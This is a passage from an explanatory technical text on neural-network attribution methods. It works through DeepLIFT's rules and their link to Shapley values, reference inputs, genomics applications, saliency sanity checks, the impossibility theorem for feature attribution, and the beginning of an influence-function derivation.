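A multiplier is like a derivative, but it covers the whole distance from the reference rather than a tiny step. Multipliers also combine like derivatives. If *x* affects the output *z* through hidden units *y₁*, *y₂* and so on, then

*m*(*x*, *z*) = Σ *m*(*x*, *yⱼ*) *m*(*yⱼ*, *z*)

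where the sum runs over the hidden units. This chain rule lets the computer start at the output and work back through the layers, so a single backward pass gives the multipliers for every part of the input. Changing one pixel at a time would take 784 extra runs for an MNIST digit.

The chain rule requires a multiplier for each step. In a linear layer, the multiplier is the weight (the Linear rule). Subtracting the two runs cancels the layer's constants, so they receive no contribution. For a function with one input, such as a ReLU, the simplest multiplier is the change in its output divided by the change in its input (the Rescale rule). If the change in the input is close to zero, DeepLIFT uses the ordinary gradient instead.

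For the network with two copies of a pattern, and (0, 0) as the reference, the calculation starts from these values:

| Quantity | Reference input (0, 0) | Real input (1, 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *i₁* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *i₂* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *z* = 1 − *i₁* − *i₂* | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| *h* = max(0, *z*) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| *y* = 1 − *h* | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The multiplier from each input to *z* is its weight, −1. From *z* to *h* it is −1/−2 = 0.5, and from *h* to *y* it is −1. The product is (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. Each input differs from its reference by 1, so each gets an attribution score of 0.5, and the scores add up to the full change in *y*.

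The Rescale rule also removes the jump at the threshold. With a reference of *x* = 0, the input to the unit that computes max(0, *x* − 10) scores 0 at *x* = 9.9 and 0.1 at *x* = 10.1.

### When inputs cancel each other

The Rescale rule can still mislead when one input cancels part of another. Shrikumar and colleagues use a network that computes the smaller of two numbers:

min(*i₁*, *i₂*) = *i₁* − max(0, *i₁* − *i₂*)

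Suppose the input is (5, 3) and the reference is (0, 0). The ReLU receives 5 − 3 = 2 and passes it on unchanged, so its multiplier is 1. *i₁* contributes 5 to the ReLU's result and *i₂* contributes −3. The output is *i₁* minus the ReLU's result, so the score for *i₁* is 5 − 5 = 0 and the score for *i₂* is 0 − (−3) = 3. The smaller input is assigned the entire output, although the output would be 0 if either input were 0. Gradients have the same problem here, and so do integrated gradients, which average the gradients along a path from the reference to the input.

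A third rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative contributions separately. Let *f* be the non-linear function, *x*⁰ its input in the reference run, Δ*x*⁺ the sum of the positive contributions to its input, and Δ*x*⁻ the sum of the negative ones. The effect of the positive part is the average of its effect before and after adding the negative part:

Δ*y*⁺ = ½[*f*(*x*⁰ + Δ*x*⁺) − *f*(*x*⁰)] + ½[*f*(*x*⁰ + Δ*x*⁻ + Δ*x*⁺) − *f*(*x*⁰ + Δ*x*⁻)]

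The formula for Δ*y*⁻ swaps the two parts. Each part then has its own multiplier, Δ*y*⁺/Δ*x*⁺ or Δ*y*⁻/Δ*x*⁻.

In the example, the positive part is 5 and the negative part is −3. Adding the positive part first raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 5, and adding it second raises the output from 0 to 2, for an average of 3.5. Adding the negative part first has no effect, and adding it second lowers the output from 5 to 2, for an average of −1.5. The score for *i₁* is now 5 − 3.5 = 1.5, and the score for *i₂* is 0 − (−1.5) = 1.5.

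The Rescale rule is sometimes a better choice than RevealCancel. Suppose a unit detects a pattern and fires only if its input exceeds 2, with *f*(*x*) = max(0, *x* − 2). A random stretch of DNA contributes 4 and −3, so the input is 1 and the unit outputs 0. Rescale gives both parts a contribution of zero. RevealCancel gives them 1 and −1, because the positive part alone would have made the unit fire. Shrikumar and colleagues prefer Rescale when an input below the threshold is probably noise.

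### The connection to Shapley values

The averaging in RevealCancel comes from Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The players join one at a time, and each receives the amount they add to the total. A player's Shapley value is the average of this amount over every possible order of joining. For a network, an input "joins" when its value changes from the reference value to its actual one.

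For min(5, 3), whichever input is added first contributes nothing and the second contributes 3, so each has a Shapley value of 1.5, the same as RevealCancel gives. In the example with two copies of a pattern, whichever copy is added first contributes 1 and the second contributes nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5, which the Rescale rule already gave.

Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for an image or a long stretch of DNA because the number of possible orders grows so quickly with the number of inputs. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee place DeepLIFT in a family of methods that explain an output as a sum of one term per input, and connect this family to Shapley values. Shrikumar and colleagues describe DeepLIFT as a fast approximation of Shapley values.

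The approximation can be wrong even for a single ReLU. If a unit computes max(0, *a* + *b* − 3) and the inputs change from (0, 0) to (4, 1), its output rises by 2. Both DeepLIFT rules divide this in proportion to the inputs, giving 1.6 to *a* and 0.4 to *b*, but the Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5. Jung and Oh (2021) point out in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* that such errors can build up over many layers. They avoid most of these errors by treating the feature maps of the last convolutional layer as the inputs. In networks like ResNet, the layers between those maps and the softmax are linear, so the scores for whole feature maps exactly equal their Shapley values.

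### Which output to explain

Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the weighted sum just before a network's final probability rather than the probability itself. Suppose the sum is *x₁* + *x₂* and a sigmoid function converts it to a probability. The reference input (0, 0) gives a probability of 0.5. If *x₁* is 100 and *x₂* is 0, the probability is almost exactly 1 and *x₁* gets a score of 0.5. If both are 100, the probability is still almost 1, but the two inputs share the increase, so the score for *x₁* falls to 0.25 even though *x₁* still adds 100 to the sum.

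A softmax compares all the classes with each other, so adding the same amount to every class's sum changes none of the probabilities. DeepLIFT therefore subtracts an input's average contribution over all the classes from its contribution to each one. An input that contributes equally to every class then gets a score of zero.

### Erasing parts of digits

Shrikumar and colleagues first tested DeepLIFT on a convolutional network that classified 99.2% of MNIST test images correctly. The task was to turn one digit into another by erasing pixels, for example removing the left-hand strokes of an 8 to leave a 3. For each pixel, they subtracted its attribution score for the new digit from its score for the original one. They then erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels, or 20% of the image. They measured success by how far this shifted the network's log-odds (the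 logarithm of the ratio of the two digits' probabilities) towards the new digit.

Across 1,000 images, DeepLIFT with RevealCancel did better than gradient × input, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals at each ReLU during the backward pass. The test suits DeepLIFT's scores because erasing a pixel sets it to black, its value in the reference input.

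DeepLIFT's advantage here seems to have come from treating positive and negative contributions separately, as the RevealCancel rule does. When Shrikumar and colleagues used the Rescale rule in some layers instead, DeepLIFT did worse. Solving saturation probably wasn't the reason. Integrated gradients also handle saturation, yet they did about as well as gradient × input, which suggests that saturation was rare in this network.

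### Two motifs in simulated DNA

The second test used simulated DNA. Regulatory proteins, which control the activity of genes, attach to DNA at short patterns called motifs. GATA1 and TAL1 are two such proteins, and CAGATG, for example, strongly matches the TAL1 motif. Shrikumar and colleagues generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies of each motif at random positions. The sequences were divided equally into four groups, containing both motifs, only GATA1's, only TAL1's or neither. The researchers trained one network with three outputs, to detect the GATA1 motif, the TAL1 motif and the presence of both.

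They then added up the scores of the letters in each stretch that resembled a motif. A good method should give TAL1 motifs high scores for the "TAL1" output and low scores for the "GATA1" output. For the "both" output, each motif should score higher when the other is present, because that output requires both motifs.

That output resembles the minimum of two numbers, and the same failure occurred. In some sequences with both motifs, gradient × input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with only the Rescale rule gave a strong TAL1 match a total score of zero or less. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this. Guided backpropagation multiplied by the input never had this problem, but its scores for the "both" output were no higher when both motifs were present than when only one was, so they did not reflect the cooperation between the motifs. It also gave TAL1 positive scores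 for the "GATA1" output.

The threshold problem also appeared with guided backpropagation and gradient × input. Their scores rose suddenly once a stretch of the sequence matched the motif fairly well, then hardly changed for better matches, so a chance near-match such as CAGTTG could score too high.

DeepLIFT gave the cleanest scores with its Rescale rule in the convolutional layers and its RevealCancel rule in the fully connected layer. Shrikumar and colleagues think this worked because convolutional units act as motif detectors, and the input to a detector that doesn't fire is mostly noise.

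An earlier version of the method had only Rescale-type rules for the ReLU. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, tested it on a similar task and showed a sequence in which the method found both patterns while gradient × input missed GATA. In the 2017 results, however, Rescale sometimes missed a motif too.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) repeats the DNA experiment but measures success by how close each method comes to the Shapley values. It estimates these values for 50 sequences, using about 800,000 rounds of random sampling per sequence. Among the methods that use a backward pass, the combination of the two rules came closest. Only repeated sampling and the paper's own, slower method were more accurate. This supports DeepLIFT as an approximation of Shapley values, at least in a network with only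 three layers of weights.

### Choosing the reference input

Every score depends on the reference input. In the network with two copies of a pattern, the reference (0, 0) gives each copy a score of 0.5. With the reference (1, 0), both scores are zero because the output is already 1 with one copy. Neither result is wrong, since the scores divide the difference between the actual output and the reference output, which is 1 when the reference has no copies and 0 when it has one. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reports the same effect in a regression model, where an input with a large score could be irrelevant under another reference.

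Shrikumar and colleagues advise researchers to choose a reference by asking what they want to measure differences against. With their all-black reference for MNIST, any pixel that is black in the real image scores zero because it doesn't differ from the reference. This includes the empty space to the left of a 3, even though that space distinguishes it from an 8. For other images, Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, suggest using the background colour or a blurred copy of the picture as the reference. With a blurred copy, the scores measure how the fine detail changes the output.

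DNA has no obvious blank input to use as the reference. A network usually receives each letter as four numbers, one each for A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the letter that is present and 0 for the others. In the simulation, Shrikumar and colleagues set these numbers to the background frequencies of the letters (0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3) at every position of the reference. They also got sensible results by using several shuffled copies of each sequence as references and averaging the scores. A shuffled copy contains the same letters, so the scores reflect how the letters are arranged rather than how common each one is.

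Later studies have made many different choices:

- *Multiscale footprints reveal the organization of cis-regulatory elements* uses 20 shuffled copies of each sequence, which preserve how often each pair of letters occurs side by side.
- *Neural network modeling of differential binding between wild-type and mutant CTCF* uses a row of Ns, the symbol for an unknown letter.
- *Cross‐Species Prediction of Transcription Factor Binding by Adversarial Training* uses zeros throughout.
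- *DARDN* compares binding sites gained in cancer with an average of "constitutive" sites, the other class that its network was trained to recognize. Its scores therefore explain what sets the gained sites apart, and a motif common to both classes may score low.

A researcher who doesn't want to depend on one reference can average over many. DeepSHAP extends DeepLIFT to do this, explaining the difference between an output and the average output for a set of references. *Dissection of core promoter syntax through single nucleotide resolution modeling* uses DeepSHAP with 100 shuffled regulatory sequences. The researcher still has to choose the set, and *Deep Learning and Explainable AI* (2025), a review of methods in genetics, finds no consensus or established guideline for choosing a reference.

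### From scores to motifs

Genomics became one of DeepLIFT's main uses. A table of scores for millions of DNA letters is hard to read, so researchers usually pass it to TF-MoDISco, a program that cuts out high-scoring stretches, groups similar ones and averages each group into a motif.

Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021), in *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, applied these steps to BPNet, a convolutional network that predicts where four proteins attach to DNA in mouse stem cells. They found 51 motifs. Eighteen were unusually long, and most of these came from retrotransposons, stretches of DNA that have copied themselves around the genome. The DeepLIFT scores picked out the short parts of these stretches that predicted binding, whereas counting common letters would have marked the whole repeated stretch as important. They then chose 11 representative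 motifs and located 241,005 copies of them.

Experiments gave better evidence for these motifs than the network's own predictions did. Other researchers had earlier removed either Oct4 or Sox2, two of the proteins, from cells and recorded which regions of DNA became more or less accessible. The motif copies with the highest DeepLIFT-based scores overlapped these regions more often than copies found by two standard motif-search programs. Avsec and colleagues also used the network to predict how nearby motifs affect each other. They confirmed, by editing single letters of DNA in living cells, that one protein often helps another bind more than it is helped in return.

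Agreement with laboratory measurements isn't always so close. *Deciphering regulatory DNA sequences and noncoding genetic variants using neural network models* compares DeepLIFT scores with another method's scores from the same experiment, which tested the activity of many DNA fragments. The correlation was 0.43 across about 328,000 possible motif sites. Of the 51,730 sites that at least one method marked as significant, both marked only 20%, though this is four times as many as chance would produce.

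DeepLIFT can also expose a fault in what a network has learned. In *ChromBPNet*, Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict chromatin accessibility, meaning how open each stretch of DNA is to proteins. Their training data came from experiments in which an enzyme cuts DNA where it is open. When they used DeepLIFT to explain the predicted total number of cuts, the high-scoring letters matched known protein motifs. For the predicted positions of the cuts, many high-scoring letters instead matched sequences the enzyme prefers, which showed that the network had learned the enzyme's preferences along with the biology. They then trained a separate model of those preferences so that the main model could learn what remained.

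Liu, Jessa and colleagues (2026), in *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development*, used ChromBPNet models for 189 types of human fetal cell. DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco produced 508 motifs, of which 493 were associated with more accessible DNA and 15 with less. More than half were combinations of two sites. One of these combined GATA and TAL motifs, much like the pair that Shrikumar and colleagues planted in their simulation, but in real DNA the two sites had a preferred spacing and orientation.

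Attribution scores alone could not show whether two motifs cooperate, because each letter gets only one number. Liu and colleagues therefore inserted the motifs into background sequences, separately and together, and compared the predictions. In 67 of 138 combinations, the joint effect differed significantly from what the separate effects would give. They also checked the direction of the motifs' effects against genetic variants in people. Variants in the 493 "opening" motifs tended to lower the activity of nearby genes, and variants in the 15 "closing" motifs tended to raise it. Only a small fraction of the known variants fell within the motifs, but this evidence doesn't come from the networks.

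Anshul Kundaje, who helped develop DeepLIFT, co-authored the BPNet, ChromBPNet and fetal-cell studies. *Distinctive DNA sequence features define epigenetic longevity of inflammatory memory* is among the studies that use the same steps for more specialized questions.

### Finding planted variants

We rarely know every variant in a real genome that an explanation should identify. In *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, Reynolds and Pan (2025) therefore added artificial variants with known links to height to more than half a million real ones. They trained networks to predict height from the DNA of about 300,000 people in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. There were 100 artificial variants of each of four types. Additive variants have an effect that grows with each copy a person carries. Dominant variants have their full effect with one copy, while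 recessive variants need two. The fourth type consists of pairs that affect height only in combination.

The table shows how many of the planted variants each method ranked in the top 1%. The last row is a standard genetic analysis that tests each variant separately, without a neural network.

| Method | Additive | Dominant | Recessive | Interacting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 100% | 99% | 15% | 20% |
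| DeepLIFT | 100% | 39% | 1% | 20% |
| DeepLIFT, averaged over noisy copies of the input | 100% | 99% | 24% | 21% |
| One variant at a time | 100% | 83% | 0% | 0% |

The plain gradient, which DeepLIFT was designed to improve on, did best overall once Reynolds and Pan also counted false positives and consistency between retrained networks. Integrated gradients gave almost the same results as DeepLIFT.

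The reference input may explain much of DeepLIFT's poor result. Reynolds and Pan used the most common genotype for each variant, so anyone with that genotype did not differ from the reference and scored zero. For an uncommon variant, most people score zero, which lowers its average score however strongly the network relies on it. Adding noise to the input made these differences non-zero, and DeepLIFT then found nearly all the dominant variants.

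The benchmark also did not test RevealCancel, the rule that did best at recognizing cooperation in 2017. It used DeepLIFT from the software library Captum, which applies the Rescale rule, according to *Deep interpretability for GWAS* (2020). Jung and Oh also chose Rescale, because programmers can implement it just by replacing the gradient of each non-linear function.

The review article *Transformer models in genomics* lists two continuing problems with DeepLIFT-style scores: they depend on the reference, and they are sensitive to correlated inputs, which are common in DNA because people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together. According to the review, changing each DNA letter in turn comes closer to what a laboratory mutation measures, but takes far more computation across a whole genome. This method would still miss both copies of a redundant motif, because disrupting either one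 alone leaves the network's output unchanged.

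## What attribution scores establish and what they do not

Reynolds and Pan planted the variants, so they knew which inputs an explanation should identify. Researchers usually don't know this, so they have looked for other ways to judge attribution scores. They have proved when different methods must agree and scrambled networks to see whether the scores change.

### When different methods give the same scores

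*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) showed that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, gradient × input and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) do almost the same calculation. LRP starts with the value of an output and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn. For each path from an input to the output, all three methods multiply the weights on the path by one factor for every non-linear function on it. They add these products and multiply the sum by the input or, in DeepLIFT, by the input's difference from its reference value. Otherwise, the methods differ only in the factor. In the table, *z* is the number that enters the function *f*, and *z*⁰ is its value in the reference run.

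| Method | Factor at each non-linear function |
|---|---|
| Gradient × input | The derivative, *f*′(*z*) |
| LRP | *f*(*z*) / *z* |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (*f*(*z*) − *f*(*z*⁰)) / (*z* − *z*⁰) |

For a ReLU, gradient × input and LRP have the same factor, which is 1 if *z* is positive and 0 if it is negative. DeepLIFT also has this factor if the reference is all zeros and no layer adds a constant, because every *z*⁰ is then zero. Integrated gradients also agree in this case. Shrinking the input towards zero shrinks every sum in the network in proportion, so no ReLU switches on or off along the way and the gradient stays the same.

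All these methods gave the same misleading scores for the network that computes the smaller of two numbers because that network has no constants. The Rescale rule improved on gradients for the threshold unit and the network with two copies of a pattern, both of which have constants. In a ReLU network without constants, the Rescale rule with a zero reference gives the same scores as gradient × input.

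In other networks, DeepLIFT only approximates integrated gradients. It averages the gradient of each non-linear function separately and multiplies the averages, whereas integrated gradients averages the gradient of the whole network. Ancona and colleagues found that the approximation was usually good, especially in simple models.

DeepLIFT's scores may not add up to the change in output when a network multiplies activations together. For example, the output of ReLU(*x₁* − 1) × ReLU(*x₂*) rises from 0 to 3 when the inputs change from (0, 0) to (2, 3). DeepLIFT, with the ordinary gradient for the multiplication, gives each input a score of 3, for a total of 6. Integrated gradients give 2.25 and 0.75, which correctly add up to 3. Shapley values also add up to 3, but give 1.5 to each input. Transformers multiply activations together when they pass information between tokens, so applying DeepLIFT's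 rules to a language model requires an extra rule for products.

### Averaging over references

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values have three properties at once. First, the scores add up to the difference between the output and its reference value. Second, an absent input scores zero. Third, an input's score doesn't fall if the network changes so that the input adds at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present. DeepLIFT has the first two properties but can violate the third. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed Deep SHAP, which computes Shapley values for small components of a network and combines them using DeepLIFT's multipliers. This first version used the average of the inputs as its single reference.

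*Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2019) corrected this by averaging the scores instead of the references. Suppose a unit computes max(0, *x*), the references are −4 and 4, and the input is 4. The average reference is 0, which gives a score of 4. But the score is 4 relative to the first reference and 0 relative to the second, so the average score is 2. This is correct if the aim is to explain the difference from the average output, because the unit outputs 4 for the input and an average of 2 for the references.

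Chen and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and found that DeepLIFT with an all-zero reference gave low scores to dark parts of the photographs. Averaging over 1,000 random references removed this bias. They also explained a prediction of a 67-year-old man's risk of dying within 15 years. His age and sex drove the prediction when he was compared with the general population, but neither mattered much when he was compared with other men over 60.

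DeepLIFT makes errors with each reference, and using more references doesn't correct them. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes these errors as a bias.

### Scrambling the network

An edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in an image, uses no neural network, but its output can look like a convincing attribution map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore tested whether attribution maps depend on the network they are meant to explain. (This is the same Adebayo who now heads Guide Labs.)

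"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests of attribution methods. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back to the first layer, and checks how much the maps change. The second trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorized more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A method whose maps barely change can't be explaining what the network learned.

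Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, and guided backpropagation failed. Gradient × input and integrated gradients had mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative scores disappeared almost immediately. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input. On MNIST, every black pixel scores zero regardless of what the network computes, so the map always looks like the digit. DeepLIFT with a black reference has the same weakness.

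*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) tested eight methods, including DeepLIFT, on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. These methods all pass something other than the plain gradient back through the network. Only DeepLIFT's maps depended on the later layers. For a picture of a cat and a dog, one version of LRP gave nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

Sixt and colleagues traced many of the failures to repeated averaging. Several of the methods pass back only positive contributions. Suppose each layer has two units and sends two-thirds of a unit's score to the unit in the same position and one-third to the other. Scores of (1, 0) at the output become (0.67, 0.33) after one layer and (0.502, 0.498) after five. Scores of (0, 1) become (0.498, 0.502) after five layers, so the scores are nearly the same whichever class the researcher asks about.

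DeepLIFT avoids this because it passes back both positive and negative contributions, and a negative weight turns a positive contribution into a negative one. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing from DeepLIFT, it failed like the others, which is good evidence that they had found the cause. But passing the test shows only that the scores depend on the weights, so DeepLIFT could pass and still divide the output badly among the inputs.

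### Objections to the scrambling tests

A method can fail a sanity check because of the images used to test it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit, so a good map may highlight the digit whether the network is trained or random. They made a harder task by placing two ImageNet photographs side by side and training a network to name the object from one group of classes and ignore the other. For an espresso beside a baboon, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for a random one.

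So guided backpropagation does depend on the network in some way. But Yona and Greenfeld compared whole networks, including their early layers, so their result is compatible with the finding that guided backpropagation ignores the last layers. Sixt and colleagues had also confirmed that a programming error in the 2018 study made its maps look unaffected even by random early layers.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change when a network's layers are randomized. Pure noise would score very well, because two noisy maps never look alike, so the ranking favours noisy methods such as plain gradients. Randomizing the top layers also leaves much of the network intact. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the later layers can't use it, and a faithful map should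 leave the lake blank both before and after randomization. In a ResNet-34, even the class scores stayed correlated with the original ones after Binder and colleagues randomized a layer, because skip connections carry signals around it.

The researchers also covered parts of images with blurred patches and measured the effect on the output. Guided backpropagation and LRP identified the important parts better than plain gradients, gradient × input or integrated gradients did. Several of the researchers had helped to develop LRP. A map can also do well on this test just by finding the main object, so the result doesn't show that a method can separate the evidence for "cat" from the evidence for "dog".

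*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that maps that fail the weight test show which information in the input the network used, rather than a score for each pixel. The test is still used, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which applies it to a new vision transformer.

### The impossibility theorem

Even scores that depend on the network may not answer the question a person has. A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, and a doctor may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. Both are asking how the network's output would change if one input changed a little. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that many attribution methods can be no better than random guessing at answering such questions.

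The theorem covers methods that meet two conditions. The scores must be complete, meaning that they add up to the difference between the actual output and the reference output (or the average output, if there are many references). They must also be linear, in the sense that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score its own function would give it. Integrated gradients and exact Shapley values meet both conditions.

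The theorem also assumes that the network could behave one way near the actual input and another way further off, as any reasonably large ReLU network could. Finally, it requires some of the references to lie outside the range of small changes the user is asking about.

A network with a single input is enough to show the problem. Suppose the input is 1 and the reference is 0. Completeness then fixes the score, which has to be the output at 1 minus the output at 0. Each of these four networks follows one straight line up to 0.5 and another (or the same one) after it:

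| Network | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Networks A, B and C have the same score, but a small increase in the input raises A's output, lowers B's and leaves C's unchanged. Network D has a score of zero, although its output is rising twice as fast as A's. These scores correctly give the difference from the reference, but the loan applicant can't use them to answer their question.

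Bilodeau and colleagues prove the same for any number of inputs. For any two kinds of local behaviour, there are two networks, one with each kind, in which the input in question has the same score. Any rule for turning scores into yes-or-no answers must therefore fail on one of the two, unless the user knows something else about the network. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect, but Network D shows why that doesn't follow.

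DeepLIFT isn't mentioned in the theorem. It doesn't always meet the linearity condition, because its scores depend on both the function a network computes and how the network computes it. But its scores are complete in ordinary networks, so it fails in the same way whenever a network uses only one of its inputs, as in the table.

A worst-case proof does not show how often the scores are misleading in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed single inputs by up to 10% of their range. SHAP (a family of estimates of Shapley values) and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but no method did well on the three image datasets. The image tests were hard because they treated each pixel as a separate input, and a single pixel seldom matters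 much.

Some questions about an input's effect can still be answered. In a linear model, all these methods correctly identify each input's effect. The gradient gives the effect of a tiny change by definition. To find the effect of a larger change, a researcher can change the input and run the network again. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and the researcher wants to detect an effect of at least 0.01 from changes of up to 0.05. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, each randomly chosen change has a 40% chance of revealing the effect, so five runs would find it 92% of the time. For ten pixels together, they estimate that finding such an effect more than 90% of the time takes about 20,000 runs.

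The DNA studies used DeepLIFT scores to find motifs, then changed the DNA to test them. Scoring groups of inputs may also help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs can fail even on very simple functions of correlated inputs, where scores for groups can succeed.

### Inputs the network has never met

If DeepLIFT's reference input is unlike anything in the training data, the network was never trained to produce a sensible output for it. This applies to an all-black reference even on MNIST, where most pixels are black, because no training image is entirely black.

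Suppose every training example has an input of at least 1. One network outputs *x*, and another outputs *x* + max(0, 4 − 4*x*), which also equals *x* when the input is 1 or more. No test on realistic data could distinguish them. But with a reference of 0, an input of 3 scores 3 in the first network and −1 in the second, because the second outputs 4 at the reference. The scores differ only because the networks extrapolate differently to inputs below 1.

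Shapley values add a further difficulty because they depend on the network's outputs when some input features are missing. Lundberg and Lee acknowledge that most models can't handle missing inputs. A common substitute is to fill the gaps with values from other examples, but this can produce an image with half its pixels from one photograph and half from another. DeepLIFT partly avoids the problem because it runs the network only on real examples, provided the references are real examples. But the Shapley values it approximates still depend on the network's outputs for these mixed inputs.

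Tests that delete pixels have the same problem, since accuracy may drop because the damaged image looks strange. One remedy is to delete the highest-scoring pixels from the images and retrain the network on what is left. According to Sixt and colleagues, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation both did worse on this test than choosing pixels at random. However, the retrained network is not the one the researcher wanted to explain.

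Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs trained their language model, Steerling-8B, from the start to restore tokens replaced by a special mask token, in texts where anywhere from none to all of the tokens were masked. A masked reference therefore resembles inputs the model was trained on.

This answers the objection about extrapolation, but it also affects what the scores measure. A model that has learned to fill gaps can often predict a masked word from its neighbours. Masking the word then changes the output very little, so the word gets a low score even if the model relied on it when it was visible. The impossibility theorem also still applies, because a familiar reference can be just as far from the actual input as an unfamiliar one.

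### How the final layer's training changes the scores

Many image classifiers now consist of a large pretrained network with a small classifier on top, often a linear probe. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) froze the large network and trained the small classifier with two losses. The usual cross-entropy compares the classes with each other through the softmax, while binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question.

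Gairola and colleagues found that how the classifier was trained affected the attribution maps more than the method of pretraining did, even though the classifier held less than 10% of the parameters. With binary cross-entropy, more of the positive scores fell on the object. These results held for several attribution methods, including gradient × input and integrated gradients, and for both convolutional networks and transformers. People expect scores to fall on the object, but that doesn't prove the scores are faithful, since a network may be using the background. However, the maps also did better when the researchers deleted pixels and measured the effect on the output.

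They attribute the difference to the softmax, whose output doesn't change when the same amount is added to every class score. Suppose two units have activations of 2 and 1. The weights for "cat" are 1 and 0, and those for "dog" are 0 and 1, so the class scores are 2 and 1. Now add 5 to both classes' weights for the second unit. The class scores become 7 and 6, and the probabilities stay the same. But the second unit now contributes 5 to "cat", more than the first unit's 2, although it is evidence for "dog".

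Gairola and colleagues built two classifiers that differed only in a way that does not affect the cross-entropy loss, then tested them with LRP on grids of photographs. The share of positive scores that fell on the right photograph was 65.7% for one classifier and 11.9% for the other.

They did not test DeepLIFT, but subtracting the average contribution over all classes, as Shrikumar and colleagues advise, would remove this difference. In the example, the contributions to "cat" become 1 and −0.5 with either set of weights. Without this step, a map for a single class score may reflect chance differences in training.

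## Influence functions: tracing a prediction to training examples

Probes, Network Dissection and DeepLIFT examine a network as it stands after training. Influence functions connect one of the network's predictions to its training examples by estimating how the prediction would have changed if one example had been absent.

The direct way to measure a training example's effect on a prediction is to delete the example and retrain the model. Doing this for every example in Koh and Liang's main MNIST experiment would have taken 55,000 training runs. Their method avoids retraining by estimating the effect of a deletion from the trained model's gradients and Hessian.

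### Giving one example more weight

Let *L*(*z*, θ) be the loss on an example *z* when the model has parameters θ. Training on *n* examples looks for the parameters that minimize the average loss:

*R*(θ) = (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*zᵢ*, θ)

Training produces the parameters θ₀ by minimizing *R*(θ), the average loss over the *n* training examples. Koh and Liang add a small extra weight, ε, to the loss *L*(*z*, θ) on one example *z*, so that training would minimize *R*(θ) + ε*L*(*z*, θ) instead. Setting ε to −1/*n* removes the example, because it cancels that example's share of the average.

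The extra weight moves the best parameters from θ₀ to θ₀ + Δ. The gradient at a minimum is zero, so

∇*R*(θ₀ + Δ) + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ₀ + Δ) = 0

If ε is small, Δ is small too. Each gradient is then roughly its value at θ₀ plus its rate of change multiplied by Δ. For ∇*R*, the rate of change is the Hessian, *H*:

∇*R*(θ₀) + *H*Δ + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ₀) + ε∇²*L*(*z*, θ₀)Δ ≈ 0

The first term is zero if training really reached a minimum, which is the first assumption. The last term multiplies two small quantities, ε and Δ, so Koh and Liang drop it. That leaves *H*Δ ≈ −ε∇*L*(*z*, θ₀), or

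Δ ≈ −ε *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ₀)

This step needs a Hessian that exists and has an inverse. Koh and Liang therefore assume that the training loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, so it is bowl-shaped like a linear probe's loss but has no flat directions. Logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs probabilities) meets these assumptions if training also penalizes large weights, but deep networks generally do not.

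Finally, the chain rule turns the movement of the parameters into a change in the loss on a test example. Dividing Δ by ε and multiplying by the test example's gradient gives the influence score:

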